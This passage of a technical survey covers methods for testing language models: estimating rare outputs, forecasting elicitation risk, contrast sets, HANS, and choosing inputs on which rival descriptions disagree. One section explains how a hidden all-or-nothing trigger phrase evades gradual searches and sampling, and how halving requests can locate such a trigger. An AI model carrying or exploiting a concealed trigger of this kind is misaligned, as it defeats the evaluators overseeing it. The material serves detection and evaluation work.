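Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to language models with a method called RareTrap. One of the behaviours they studied was extremely long answers. Their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, estimated the chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens:

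1. They drew 1,000 random prompts, sent them to the model and measured the length of each answer.
2. They kept the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The cutoff was 878 tokens, so a random prompt passes it with a probability of about 0.1.
3. They made small random changes to the kept prompts. If a changed prompt still produced at least 878 tokens, it joined the sample, and otherwise the previous prompt counted again. The rules for proposing changes keep common prompts common, so the sample represents all prompts that pass the cutoff. This step took 900 new queries.
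4. They repeated the selection and the changes with the new sample. The next cutoffs were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens.
5. In the final sample of 1,000, about 335 answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.35 in 10,000.

The run took 3,700 queries. At that rate, the same number of ordinary random prompts would give about one hit on average, and none about 29% of the time.

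The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings where the behaviour was common enough to check. In all four, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They did not check events that were much rarer, where an error could build up over more steps.

The probability also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. RareTrap turns a list of random numbers into 40 tokens using a small language model's vocabulary. For one Nemotron model, replacing its own vocabulary with that of a small Qwen model lowered the estimated chance of an overlong answer from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues therefore use their figures to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate what real users will see.

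### Forecasting from smaller samples

A model's answers to the same query usually vary, so a query that got a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger one.

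Each probability *q* is first converted to a score, ψ = −log(−log *q*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here ψₙ is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

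Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁵. The exponent shrank by a sixth when the number of queries grew tenfold, and the line predicts that it will do so again with each further tenfold increase. The one-in-10,000 query would then have a probability of about 10⁻⁴·¹⁷, and the one-in-100,000 query about 10⁻³·⁴⁷, or 3.4 in 10,000.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used a straight-line fit to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

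Measuring very small elicitation probabilities can take many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting them. This method finds rare answers to a given query, whereas a missing exception in a description concerns rare inputs.

### Low-probability estimation

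*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare inputs by estimating how likely a random input is to produce a particular output when that probability is too small for ordinary sampling. The experiments used very small models, with one to four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, while finding the true probabilities took about 4.3 billion runs.

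One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution *r* that favours those likely to produce the target. It then corrects for the change:

$$P_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}\left[\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

If *r* makes an input 1,000 times as common as under the original distribution *p*, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a hit. The other family, activation extrapolation, does not look for such inputs. Its best method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible way. It then counts how many combinations would produce the target.

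Importance sampling did better overall, and both families beat ordinary sampling. But if importance sampling finds no input that produces the target, its estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this happens often for the rarest targets. They apply the staged approach to activations instead of prompts. Their method had less bias than the older recombination method, which tends to overestimate. The recombination method can still score better when an underestimate is much worse than a false alarm.

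All these methods need to know in advance what to look for and which inputs count:

| Method | What the tester must name | What should vary gradually | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages (RareTrap) | A level of severity | The severity of each answer | A distribution that allows small changes to each prompt |
| Forecasting | A behaviour | Each query's chance of producing it | Test queries that represent later ones, including their extremes |
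| Importance sampling | An output | The model's score for that output | A distribution with known probabilities |
| Activation extrapolation | An output | The internal activations | A distribution to sample from |

### Why an all-or-nothing trigger defeats a gradual search

A tester who suspects no particular exception can still look for inputs where the model's output differs from what the description predicts. The difficulty is finding a score that rises as inputs get closer to such a mismatch. If the phrase "for my records" triggers an exception to the description "returns the capital", every request without the phrase has a mismatch score of 0, and every request with it has a score of 1.

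If RareTrap starts with 1,000 requests that all score 0, its choice of the top 100 is arbitrary. The cutoff stays at 0, so every changed request passes. With no event between "all requests" and "requests with the phrase", the product of probabilities has just one factor, the original small probability *p*. The search is then no better than random sampling and needs about 3/*p* requests for a good chance of one hit.

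A finer score may help if the tester can see the model's output probabilities. The tester could then measure how likely the model is to answer "undefined", even when it answers "Paris". If "for my files" makes "undefined" slightly more likely than "for my holiday" does, a search can use such differences to move towards the trigger. If the model reacts only to the exact phrase, the score stays flat or varies for unrelated reasons.

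A score can also lead the search away from the failures. In Breitung (2017), *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, a system fails if one random quantity rises above 5 or another falls below −4. The second kind of failure is far more common, and the total probability of failure is about 3.17 in 100,000. Subset simulation found this probability when the score measured the distance to each limit. Breitung then replaced the distance to the second limit with a curve that is almost flat until close to the limit. The system still failed in the same cases, but the samples moved towards the first limit. The estimate was about 110 times too low, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

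The other methods have related weaknesses. If none of the test queries contains the trigger, the ten highest elicitation probabilities come from ordinary queries, and a line through them cannot predict a sudden jump. Importance sampling has to find the trigger first. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

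Activation extrapolation avoids the search, but it still relies on what the model does with ordinary inputs. If ordinary inputs never produce even a small version of the change that the trigger makes to the activations, the recorded activations probably contain too little information for a good estimate.

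## Contrast sets: small edits that change the expected output

When two rival descriptions rarely disagree, random sampling finds an input that separates them only by luck. A tester who can name a feature that the descriptions treat differently can find one more directly by changing that feature in an ordinary input. Linguists do this with minimal pairs, such as "pat" and "bat", which differ in a single sound. Because the words have different meanings, the difference in sound must matter in English.

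In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to test data. A contrast set is a group of inputs made by editing one input slightly, usually in ways that change the correct output. One of their sets starts with two photographs and a true sentence about two similar chow dogs standing face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the sentence false.

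The edits test whether a model relies on accidental patterns that the training and test data share. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence implies the other. A model that treats "cat" as a sign that there is no implication therefore loses almost no accuracy on the ordinary test. A small edit leaves most such clues in place but changes the right answer.

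### Contrast consistency

Gardner and colleagues score a model by its contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it gets every input right, including the original:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \prod_{(x,y)\in C_j}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Here *C*ⱼ is one of the *m* sets and *f*(*x*) is the model's output. The product is 1 only if every output in the set is right. A model that ignores the edited feature gives the same output before and after the edit, so if the correct output has changed, one of its two answers is wrong. Its accuracy can still average 50% over many such pairs, but its consistency will be zero.

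The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets. The editors were specialists who knew the data well, and in most cases they had created the dataset. A typical edit took one to three minutes. The models were at or near the best of their time:

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited inputs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
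| IMDb | Is a film review favourable? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
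| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The rows are not comparable with each other because the scoring rules differ between datasets and large sets are harder to get entirely right than small ones. Within a row, scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The edited inputs were not much harder for people. On four of the datasets, researchers who had not written the edits scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on them than on the originals.

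The UD English result shows what consistency adds to average accuracy. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last phrase belongs to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to "spaghetti". A parser that chose between "ate" and "spaghetti" at random would get both sentences in such a pair right 25% of the time, but the tested parser did so 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly had a fixed preference for each combination of words and hardly used the end of the phrase.

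These models are long out of date, but some newer ones show a similar gap. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four rewordings of each. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. The reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%. Most of these rewordings should leave the answer unchanged. GPT-5.4-mini handled the passive voice well but often failed when "if P then Q" became "if not Q then not P". "Answers simple logic questions correctly" is therefore a poor description of that model, though it is accurate for nearly all the original questions.

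### Editing one feature at a time

Contrast consistency compares a model with the right answers, but a description of a model should match its actual outputs, right or wrong. The procedure therefore changes:

1. List the features that each description mentions, and some that none of them mentions but that could matter.
2. Take an input that fits all the descriptions and change one feature, keeping the others as constant as possible.
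3. Write down the output that each description predicts.
4. Run the model and compare.

In the earlier example, "The coffee is too hot" gives "The, too, hot", which fits both "list the words that contain the letter T" and "list the three-letter words". Replacing "hot" with "bitter" keeps the T but changes the length, while replacing it with "old" keeps the length but removes the T. The original sentence also fits two further descriptions, on which a word must have both properties or at least one of them. The two edits separate all four:

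| Description | "The coffee is too bitter" | "The coffee is too old" |
|---|---|---|
| Contains T | The, too, bitter | The, too |
| Has three letters | The, too | The, too, old |
| Both | The, too | The, too |
| At least one | The, too, bitter | The, too, old |

If the model lists "The, too" for the first edit, it may be using length alone or requiring both properties. The second edit shows which. A tester can handle four descriptions by hand, but with many more, a program could search for inputs that separate them.

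Not every edit that changes the expected output is useful. "The tea is too hot" adds "tea" to the list under all four descriptions, because the word contains a T and has three letters. "The soup is too hot" is useful because it tests all four descriptions at once. They all predict "The, too, hot" again, so any other output means that the model uses something none of them mentions, and the candidate set needs another description.

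Writing the predictions down first guards against reinterpreting a description after seeing the output. If the model leaves out "bitter", someone who favours the description based on the letter T might decide that it always meant words that begin or end with T. This new description is legitimate, but it needs its own test.

For a dataset, a person has to supply the true outputs. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the dataset's creators write the edits, because they best understand what it is meant to test.

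### HANS: shortcuts in judging inference

A larger test of this kind targets a family of rival descriptions of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies, or entails, a hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge".

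Ordinary data contain little evidence against the shortcut. Among the 392,702 training pairs of MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the researchers found 2,158 that support it and 261 that contradict it. A model that always used the shortcut when the words overlapped, but judged every other pair correctly, would be wrong on about one pair in 1,500. Of the 261 contradicting pairs, 133 are weak evidence because the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the shortcut and add an exception for negation.

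McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. It covers word overlap and two narrower shortcuts. One is to accept any unbroken run of words from the premise as a valid conclusion, such as "the actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The other is to accept any complete clause or phrase, such as "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

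BERT, then a leading model, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut worked:

| Shortcut | Where it gives the right answer | Where it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause or phrase | 98% | 16% |

BERT's overall average is about 55%, and from that figure alone it could appear to be guessing. People's errors followed a different pattern. Crowd workers were right 75% of the time when the answer was "entailment" and 77% when it was not, and three linguists averaged 97%.

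The description "answers 'entailment' when the words overlap" is still only approximately true of BERT. BERT was never right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. But when the premise joined two nouns with "and", as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", BERT correctly rejected hypotheses like "The actor saw the doctor" 39% of the time.

Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to about 100% on all six parts of HANS. But when McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of these examples, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. In one run, BERT was trained on many passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis and none that did, and it then misclassified every passive premise that did entail the hypothesis. The researchers suggest that it had learned to answer "no entailment" for every passive premise.

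### Edited examples as training data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edits for training as well as testing. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Counterfactually augmented data combine the original reviews with these revisions.

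A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals but 55.7% on revised reviews, close to guessing. When trained on revised reviews instead, it scored 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals. Simpler models had learned to treat "romantic" as a favourable word and "horror" as an unfavourable one. Workers had no reason to edit such words, so in revised reviews they predicted the wrong sentiment. With both kinds of review in the training data, these associations cancelled out, and the network scored 81.5% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews. BERT trained on originals alone had a smaller drop, from 87.4% on originals to 82.2% on revised reviews.

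For sentence pairs from SNLI, workers changed the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. These edits distinguish a classifier that compares the two sentences from one that uses only the hypothesis. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on the ordinary test, about twice the score from guessing, but 15.4% after the premises changed. BERT, which was given both sentences, fell from 90.4% to 54.3%, so it probably relied partly on the hypothesis alone.

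### When an edit changes more than one feature

Replacing "hot" with "bitter" changed both the word's length and the position of the T, which is at the beginning or end of "The", "too" and "hot" but in the middle of "bitter". If the model leaves "bitter" out, either change could be the reason. Replacing "hot" with "sweet" avoids the problem, since "sweet" has five letters and still ends in T. Using several edits of the same feature generally helps, because they are unlikely to share a side effect.

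The side effects of an edit are harder to avoid and notice in longer texts, and language models now write many of the edits. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, a 2025 study of AI peer review, a model edited research papers to introduce flaws. Human annotators found that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness as intended, but only 79.4% were minimal. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) describes two cruder failures, in which the model returns the text unchanged or inserts "not" without changing the correct label.

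Reported validity rates can measure different things. *iFlip* (2026) counts an edit as valid if it changes the prediction of the model under study. This would be a bad filter for comparing descriptions because it discards every case in which a description predicted a change but the model's output stayed the same. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) uses a more suitable standard. An edit to the opinion about one aspect of a product or service is valid only if it reverses that opinion and leaves all the others unchanged.

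A second model often checks the edits. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editor must change only the chosen feature but can report that an edit is impossible. Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, Claude Opus tries once to correct any that fail, and the researchers discard those that fail again.

Language models used to validate test items can miss many bad ones. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had three models choose the better sentence in 348 English minimal pairs that people had already judged. The models agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official answer people did not support. A single human judge caught 47%. There were only 19 such pairs, and on a French dataset with 112 of them, the models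 came closer to matching a single human judge.

A model that screens edits can also reject good ones. Across the English and French data, Tang and Qu found that ten open language models did 18.9 points worse on pairs that people supported but Gemini 3.8 Flash had flagged than on supported pairs it had accepted. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the tested model may therefore reject the most useful edits, so people should review a sample of the rejected edits as well as the accepted ones.

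Code is better for checking features that a program can detect, such as word length. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposed possible shortcuts as short programs that return true or false for a text. A second model edited the feature out, the program confirmed that it was gone, and a third model checked that the correct label still applied. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. Removing the feature changed BERT's predictions in the expected direction for nine of ten proposed shortcuts, and the newer RoBERTa's for six. One combination of words was strongly associated with a label in the data, but neither model relied on it. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits cannot hold everything else fixed and that these programs cannot detect features such as style.

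Placebo edits, which should make no difference, show how much a model reacts to editing in general. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used them to test probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's internal activations. Several probes for opinions of a restaurant's service were about equally accurate. Reversing only the opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, while swapping neutral words for synonyms had a far smaller effect. However, when language models later checked Klein's negation edits that two model judges had accepted, they rated 12% to 22% as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact. For example, replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the criticism stronger.

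### Features that nobody thought to edit

Edits also reflect what the editor suspects. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers revised the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only 25.5% on average. The choice of editor can affect a model's score. Gardner and colleagues had specialists revise the same film reviews and used the same BERT set-up. BERT scored 84.2% on the specialists' edits, compared with 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits in the closest match among Kaushik and colleagues' results.

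Several editors will cover more features than one, and a model can suggest further features. On a dataset of toxic comments, UNMASK proposed features that covered six of the dataset's eight identity groups, without seeing the group labels. A method based on single-word statistics found mostly insults and none of the groups. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model's outputs while writing edits, because doing so would skew the test towards that model's particular mistakes. This advice suits a benchmark for many models, but a description of one model should cover its particular mistakes, so in that case it makes sense to follow up any odd output with more edits.

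Even a large contrast set cannot confirm a description. Gardner and colleagues write that these sets have "solely negative predictive power", since nobody can try every edit, and that ordinary test sets have the same limit. If the word-listing model also had the trigger "for my records", no number of edits to letters and word lengths would reveal it.

Once a tester has found a strange output by some other means, small edits can help locate its cause. The tester can delete half of the request, check whether the strange output remains, and repeat the process on the half that must contain the cause. This finds a one-word trigger in a 64-word request in six rounds, provided the word still has its effect without the text around it.

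## Choosing inputs on which rival descriptions disagree

When there are too many descriptions to compare by hand, a program can run them all on many inputs and look for inputs on which their predictions differ. This does not require the correct outputs.

### The procedure

The target is the function or model under study. A typical search goes like this:

1. Have a language model write several descriptions that fit everything observed so far. These form the candidate set. Give each a weight, the probability that it is right, with equal weights if there is no reason to prefer any.
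2. Propose a list of inputs.
3. Have the executor follow every description on every proposed input.
4. For each input, group the descriptions that lead to the same output, and add up the weights in each group.
5. Run the target on the input whose grouping is most informative.
6. Drop the descriptions that predicted a different output, or lower their weights, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
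7. Repeat, and write new descriptions if few are left.

With 20 descriptions and 50 proposed inputs, one round takes 1,000 executor runs but only one query to the target. This is worthwhile when the target's outputs are expensive, for example because a human annotator has to supply them.

### Expected information gain

Step 5 needs a measure of how informative a grouping is. The usual choice starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If description *h* has weight *w*(*h*), the uncertainty about which description is right is:

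$$H(w) = -\sum_h w(h)\log_2 w(h)$$

Four equally likely descriptions give 2 bits, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of an input *x* is the average reduction in this uncertainty, computed before anyone sees the output:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(w) - \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, H(w_{x,y})$$

*P*(*y* | *x*) is the total weight of the descriptions that predict output *y* for input *x*, and *w*ₓ,ᵧ are the weights after the target returns *y* for that input.

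If each description predicts exactly one output, the formula becomes much simpler. Consider the joint uncertainty about the right description and the target's output. It equals *H*(*w*), because anyone who knows the description also knows the output. It also equals the uncertainty about the output plus the average uncertainty about the description that remains afterwards:

$$H(w) = H(y \mid x) + \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, H(w_{x,y})$$

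Substituting this into the definition leaves only the first term:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(y \mid x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\log_2 P(y \mid x)$$

Without noise, the expected information gain is the entropy of the predicted outputs, which depends only on the weights of the groups. It is 0 when all the descriptions agree. For a given number of groups, it is highest when the groups have equal weight.

### Four rivals for the capital function

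Take the four descriptions of the capital function from earlier, and give each a weight of 1/4:

| Input | No exception | Except South America | Except countries with Spanish as an official language | Except the Americas | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | 0 bits |
| Peru | Lima | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.81 bits |
| Brazil | Brasília | undefined | Brasília | undefined | 1 bit |
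| Mexico | Mexico City | Mexico City | undefined | undefined | 1 bit |

For Peru, the groups have weights 1/4 and 3/4, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. The original definition gives the same result. If the target returns "Lima", no uncertainty is left, and if it returns "undefined", three descriptions remain, with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The weighted average is 1.19 bits, which is 0.81 less than the initial 2.

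Testing Brazil and Mexico is enough to identify the rule, because each description predicts a different pair of outputs. The true function returns "undefined" for Brazil and "Mexico City" for Mexico. These outputs fit only the description "except South America". A tester who starts with Peru may finish after one query, but needs 2.25 queries on average.

Of the 193 countries, 12 provide 1 bit of information each, 25 provide 0.81 bits each, and the other 156 provide none. A country chosen at random therefore provides 0.17 bits on average.

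The information gains change after each query. Guyana splits the four descriptions the same way Brazil does, so querying it also gives 1 bit at first, but gives nothing once the output for Brazil is known. Querying Mexico still gives 1 bit.

The best first query also depends on the weights. If "no exception" starts with a weight of 0.7 and the others with 0.1 each, Peru becomes the best first query, at 0.88 bits, compared with 0.72 for Brazil or Mexico. When an exception seems unlikely, it makes sense to check first whether there is one.

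Each of these inputs gives at most 1 bit because the four descriptions never predict more than two different outputs for any country. An input can give more when the task allows more varied outputs. In the word-listing example from the last section, each of the two edits gives 1 bit, but the sentence "The old coffee is too bitter" gives 2 because the four descriptions predict four different lists.

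### False disagreement from executor noise

The figures above assume that the executor follows every description perfectly. If it instead gives a wrong output on a random 10% of runs, the chance of at least one mistake in four runs is 34%. All four descriptions predict "Berlin" for Germany, but a single mistake would split the outputs three to one and give 0.81 bits, the same as for Peru. This is a false disagreement, since the outputs differ although the descriptions agree.

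Picking the input with the highest score makes this worse. Two different mistakes on the same country produce groups of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.5 bits, which is more than Brazil's true value. If mistakes never match, about eight of the 156 uninformative countries will score at least that high. The tester may then use a query on Germany and drop whichever descriptions the executor misapplied there, possibly including the right one.

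One remedy is to run each description several times and use the most common output. Three runs reduce the chance of a false disagreement on Germany from 34% to at most 11%, and five runs reduce it to about 3%. To save time, the program can repeat runs only for the highest-scoring inputs.

Another remedy is a noise model, which gives each description a probability for every output instead of a single prediction. The expected information gain then has a second term:

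$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \sum_h w(h)\, H(y \mid x, h)$$

The second term is the average uncertainty about the output when the description is known. Suppose the executor answers "Berlin" 90% of the time and "Bonn" 10% of the time under every description. Both terms are then 0.47 bits, so Germany still yields no information about the description. If the executor confuses the capital with "undefined" 10% of the time, Brazil yields 0.53 bits and Peru 0.41. The order is unchanged, but the tester learns less from each query.

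With a noise model, a mismatch lowers a description's weight instead of removing it:

$$w_{x,y}(h) \propto w(h)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

After "undefined" for Brazil, the two descriptions that predicted it have weights of 0.45 each, and the other two have 0.05 each. Because the lower weights are not zero, a correct description can recover from one mistake.

The noise model needs an error rate, which can come from repeated runs or from inputs where the correct execution is known. With only one run per description, the second term appears to be zero and all the noise counts as disagreement. Repetition does not correct a consistent misreading. If the executor always takes "the Americas" to mean the United States, its outputs will be stable but will follow a different rule from the one in the description.

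### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers used disagreement to choose inputs long before language models could write descriptions. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, trained a committee of simple learners on the same examples, then chose as the next query an input that half the committee classified as positive and half as negative. The committee stands in for the set of all rules that fit the examples, which is usually too complicated to measure directly. As the committee grows, the information gain approaches 1 bit per query, the maximum for a yes-or-no output.

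The simplest case is a guessing game in which the learner has to find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1 and hears whether each guess is too high or too low. After 20 random guesses, the interval known to contain the threshold has an average length of about 1/11. If each guess instead halves the remaining interval, its length after 20 guesses is about one millionth.

Seung and colleagues found their queries by drawing random inputs until the committee disagreed, and they note that the search takes longer as the learners improve. When two descriptions rarely differ, this is as slow as ordinary random testing, but the executor does the searching and the target handles only the one input on which they differ. A follow-up, *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992), treats the committee as a filter on a stream of random inputs. It shows that if the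 average gain for a two-member committee stays above some positive level, the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of queries.

Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, has a more exact version of this approach. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) built short programs without loops from a given set of components. One application was working out what deliberately obscured malware does. Their method looks for a distinguishing input. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) defines this as a new input on which the current program behaves differently from a second program that matches it on all inputs seen so far.

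A constraint solver searches together for a second program that fits the examples and a new input on which the two programs disagree. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, every program that can be built from the components and fits the examples behaves the same way. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015), the method checks whether the remaining program is correct only after this proof. No such solver exists for descriptions in ordinary language, so a tester who finds no disagreement among 1,000 inputs has not shown that two descriptions mean the same thing.

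### Letting a language model propose the inputs

There are infinitely many possible inputs, so a common approach is to have a language model propose a few and score only those. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) applies this kind of selection to rules stated in words. Its method uses a language model to write candidate rules, a sampling algorithm to track their probabilities, and an information measure to choose the next experiment. It recovered the true rule more often than earlier methods in which a language model wrote and revised hypotheses.

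*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses expected information gain in Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to work out a hidden rule. A language model proposes arrangements, and the program picks the one with the highest expected gain. The same method can choose questions for a shopping assistant, with products as the hypotheses. With this method, the assistant asked more informative questions and was more likely to find the product the customer wanted.

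Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, measured how much the scoring step adds. One of their tests was a game of twenty questions about animals, shortened to ten questions. Before each question, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, proposed five yes-or-no questions and answered each of them for every animal. The program then asked the question that split the 20 animals most evenly. At the end, the model ranked ten guesses, and the score was 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was missing. The results are averages over 15 animals and five runs each:

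| Model | Single question from the model | Model picks from five | Most even split | Split weighted by the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

Choosing the most even split of the animals worked best for all three models, though the advantage was slight for GPT-4o mini. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities worked less well than counting them equally, which Kobalczyk and colleagues attribute to the model's bias towards certain answers. Weighting descriptions this way may have the same problem, since models are biased towards short and familiar rules. Equal weights therefore seem a safer starting point than the model's confidence.

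Their second test is closer to choosing inputs for a function. The candidates were programs that a model had written from a short and often ambiguous specification. The model proposed five inputs, the researchers ran every candidate on each, and a reference program supplied the correct output for the most informative one. In the comparison condition, the model proposed a single input. The table shows the percentage of newly written programs that passed hidden tests:

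| Model and problem set | One query, model's input | One query, most informative | Four queries, model's inputs | Four queries, most informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | 67.5 | 74.4 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, HumanEval | 77.1 | 79.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | 51.3 | 58.4 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, APPS | 59.2 | 68.0 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Before any queries, the figures were about 47% and 71% on HumanEval, and between 32% and 36% on the harder APPS. Much of the improvement therefore comes from having any extra examples, which help the model write the program and show it what the user wants. The difference between the two conditions is the benefit of choosing the examples well. This benefit almost disappears for GPT-4o mini on HumanEval after four queries, but on APPS it is larger for GPT-4o mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

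Kobalczyk and colleagues also had models propose test cases that the reference program could only confirm or reject. These usually helped less than inputs with open-ended outputs, as the theory predicts. On APPS, GPT-4o mini reached 75.3% with the best four yes-or-no tests and 87.2% with the best four inputs.

### When nobody can supply the correct output

Some methods for code generation use disagreement between programs without querying a target. In S* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes several programs for a problem, and the system groups them by their outputs on a first set of inputs. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each, and a model writes new inputs meant to make their outputs differ. The system runs both programs on these inputs, and a model picks the better program based on the outputs. The final answer comes from the group with the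 most wins.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing among eight programs per problem, after discarding those that failed the public tests. Averaged over four models, choosing at random solved 53.8% of problems, having a model compare the programs without running them on new inputs solved about 55.6%, and using distinguishing inputs solved 57.5%. In the fourth method, a model writes ordinary tests, including the expected outputs. The four individual scores for this method average 55.3%, but the paper gives the average as 53.1% and concludes that such tests did not help. The advantage of distinguishing inputs over ordinary tests is therefore about two points, not four. Each experiment ran only once, so this difference is weak evidence.

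Judging the outputs still introduces errors. On a set of harder problems, OpenAI's o1-mini solved 48.5% with this method, but it wrote at least one correct program for 58.2%. A tester with access to the target would not need to guess which output is right.

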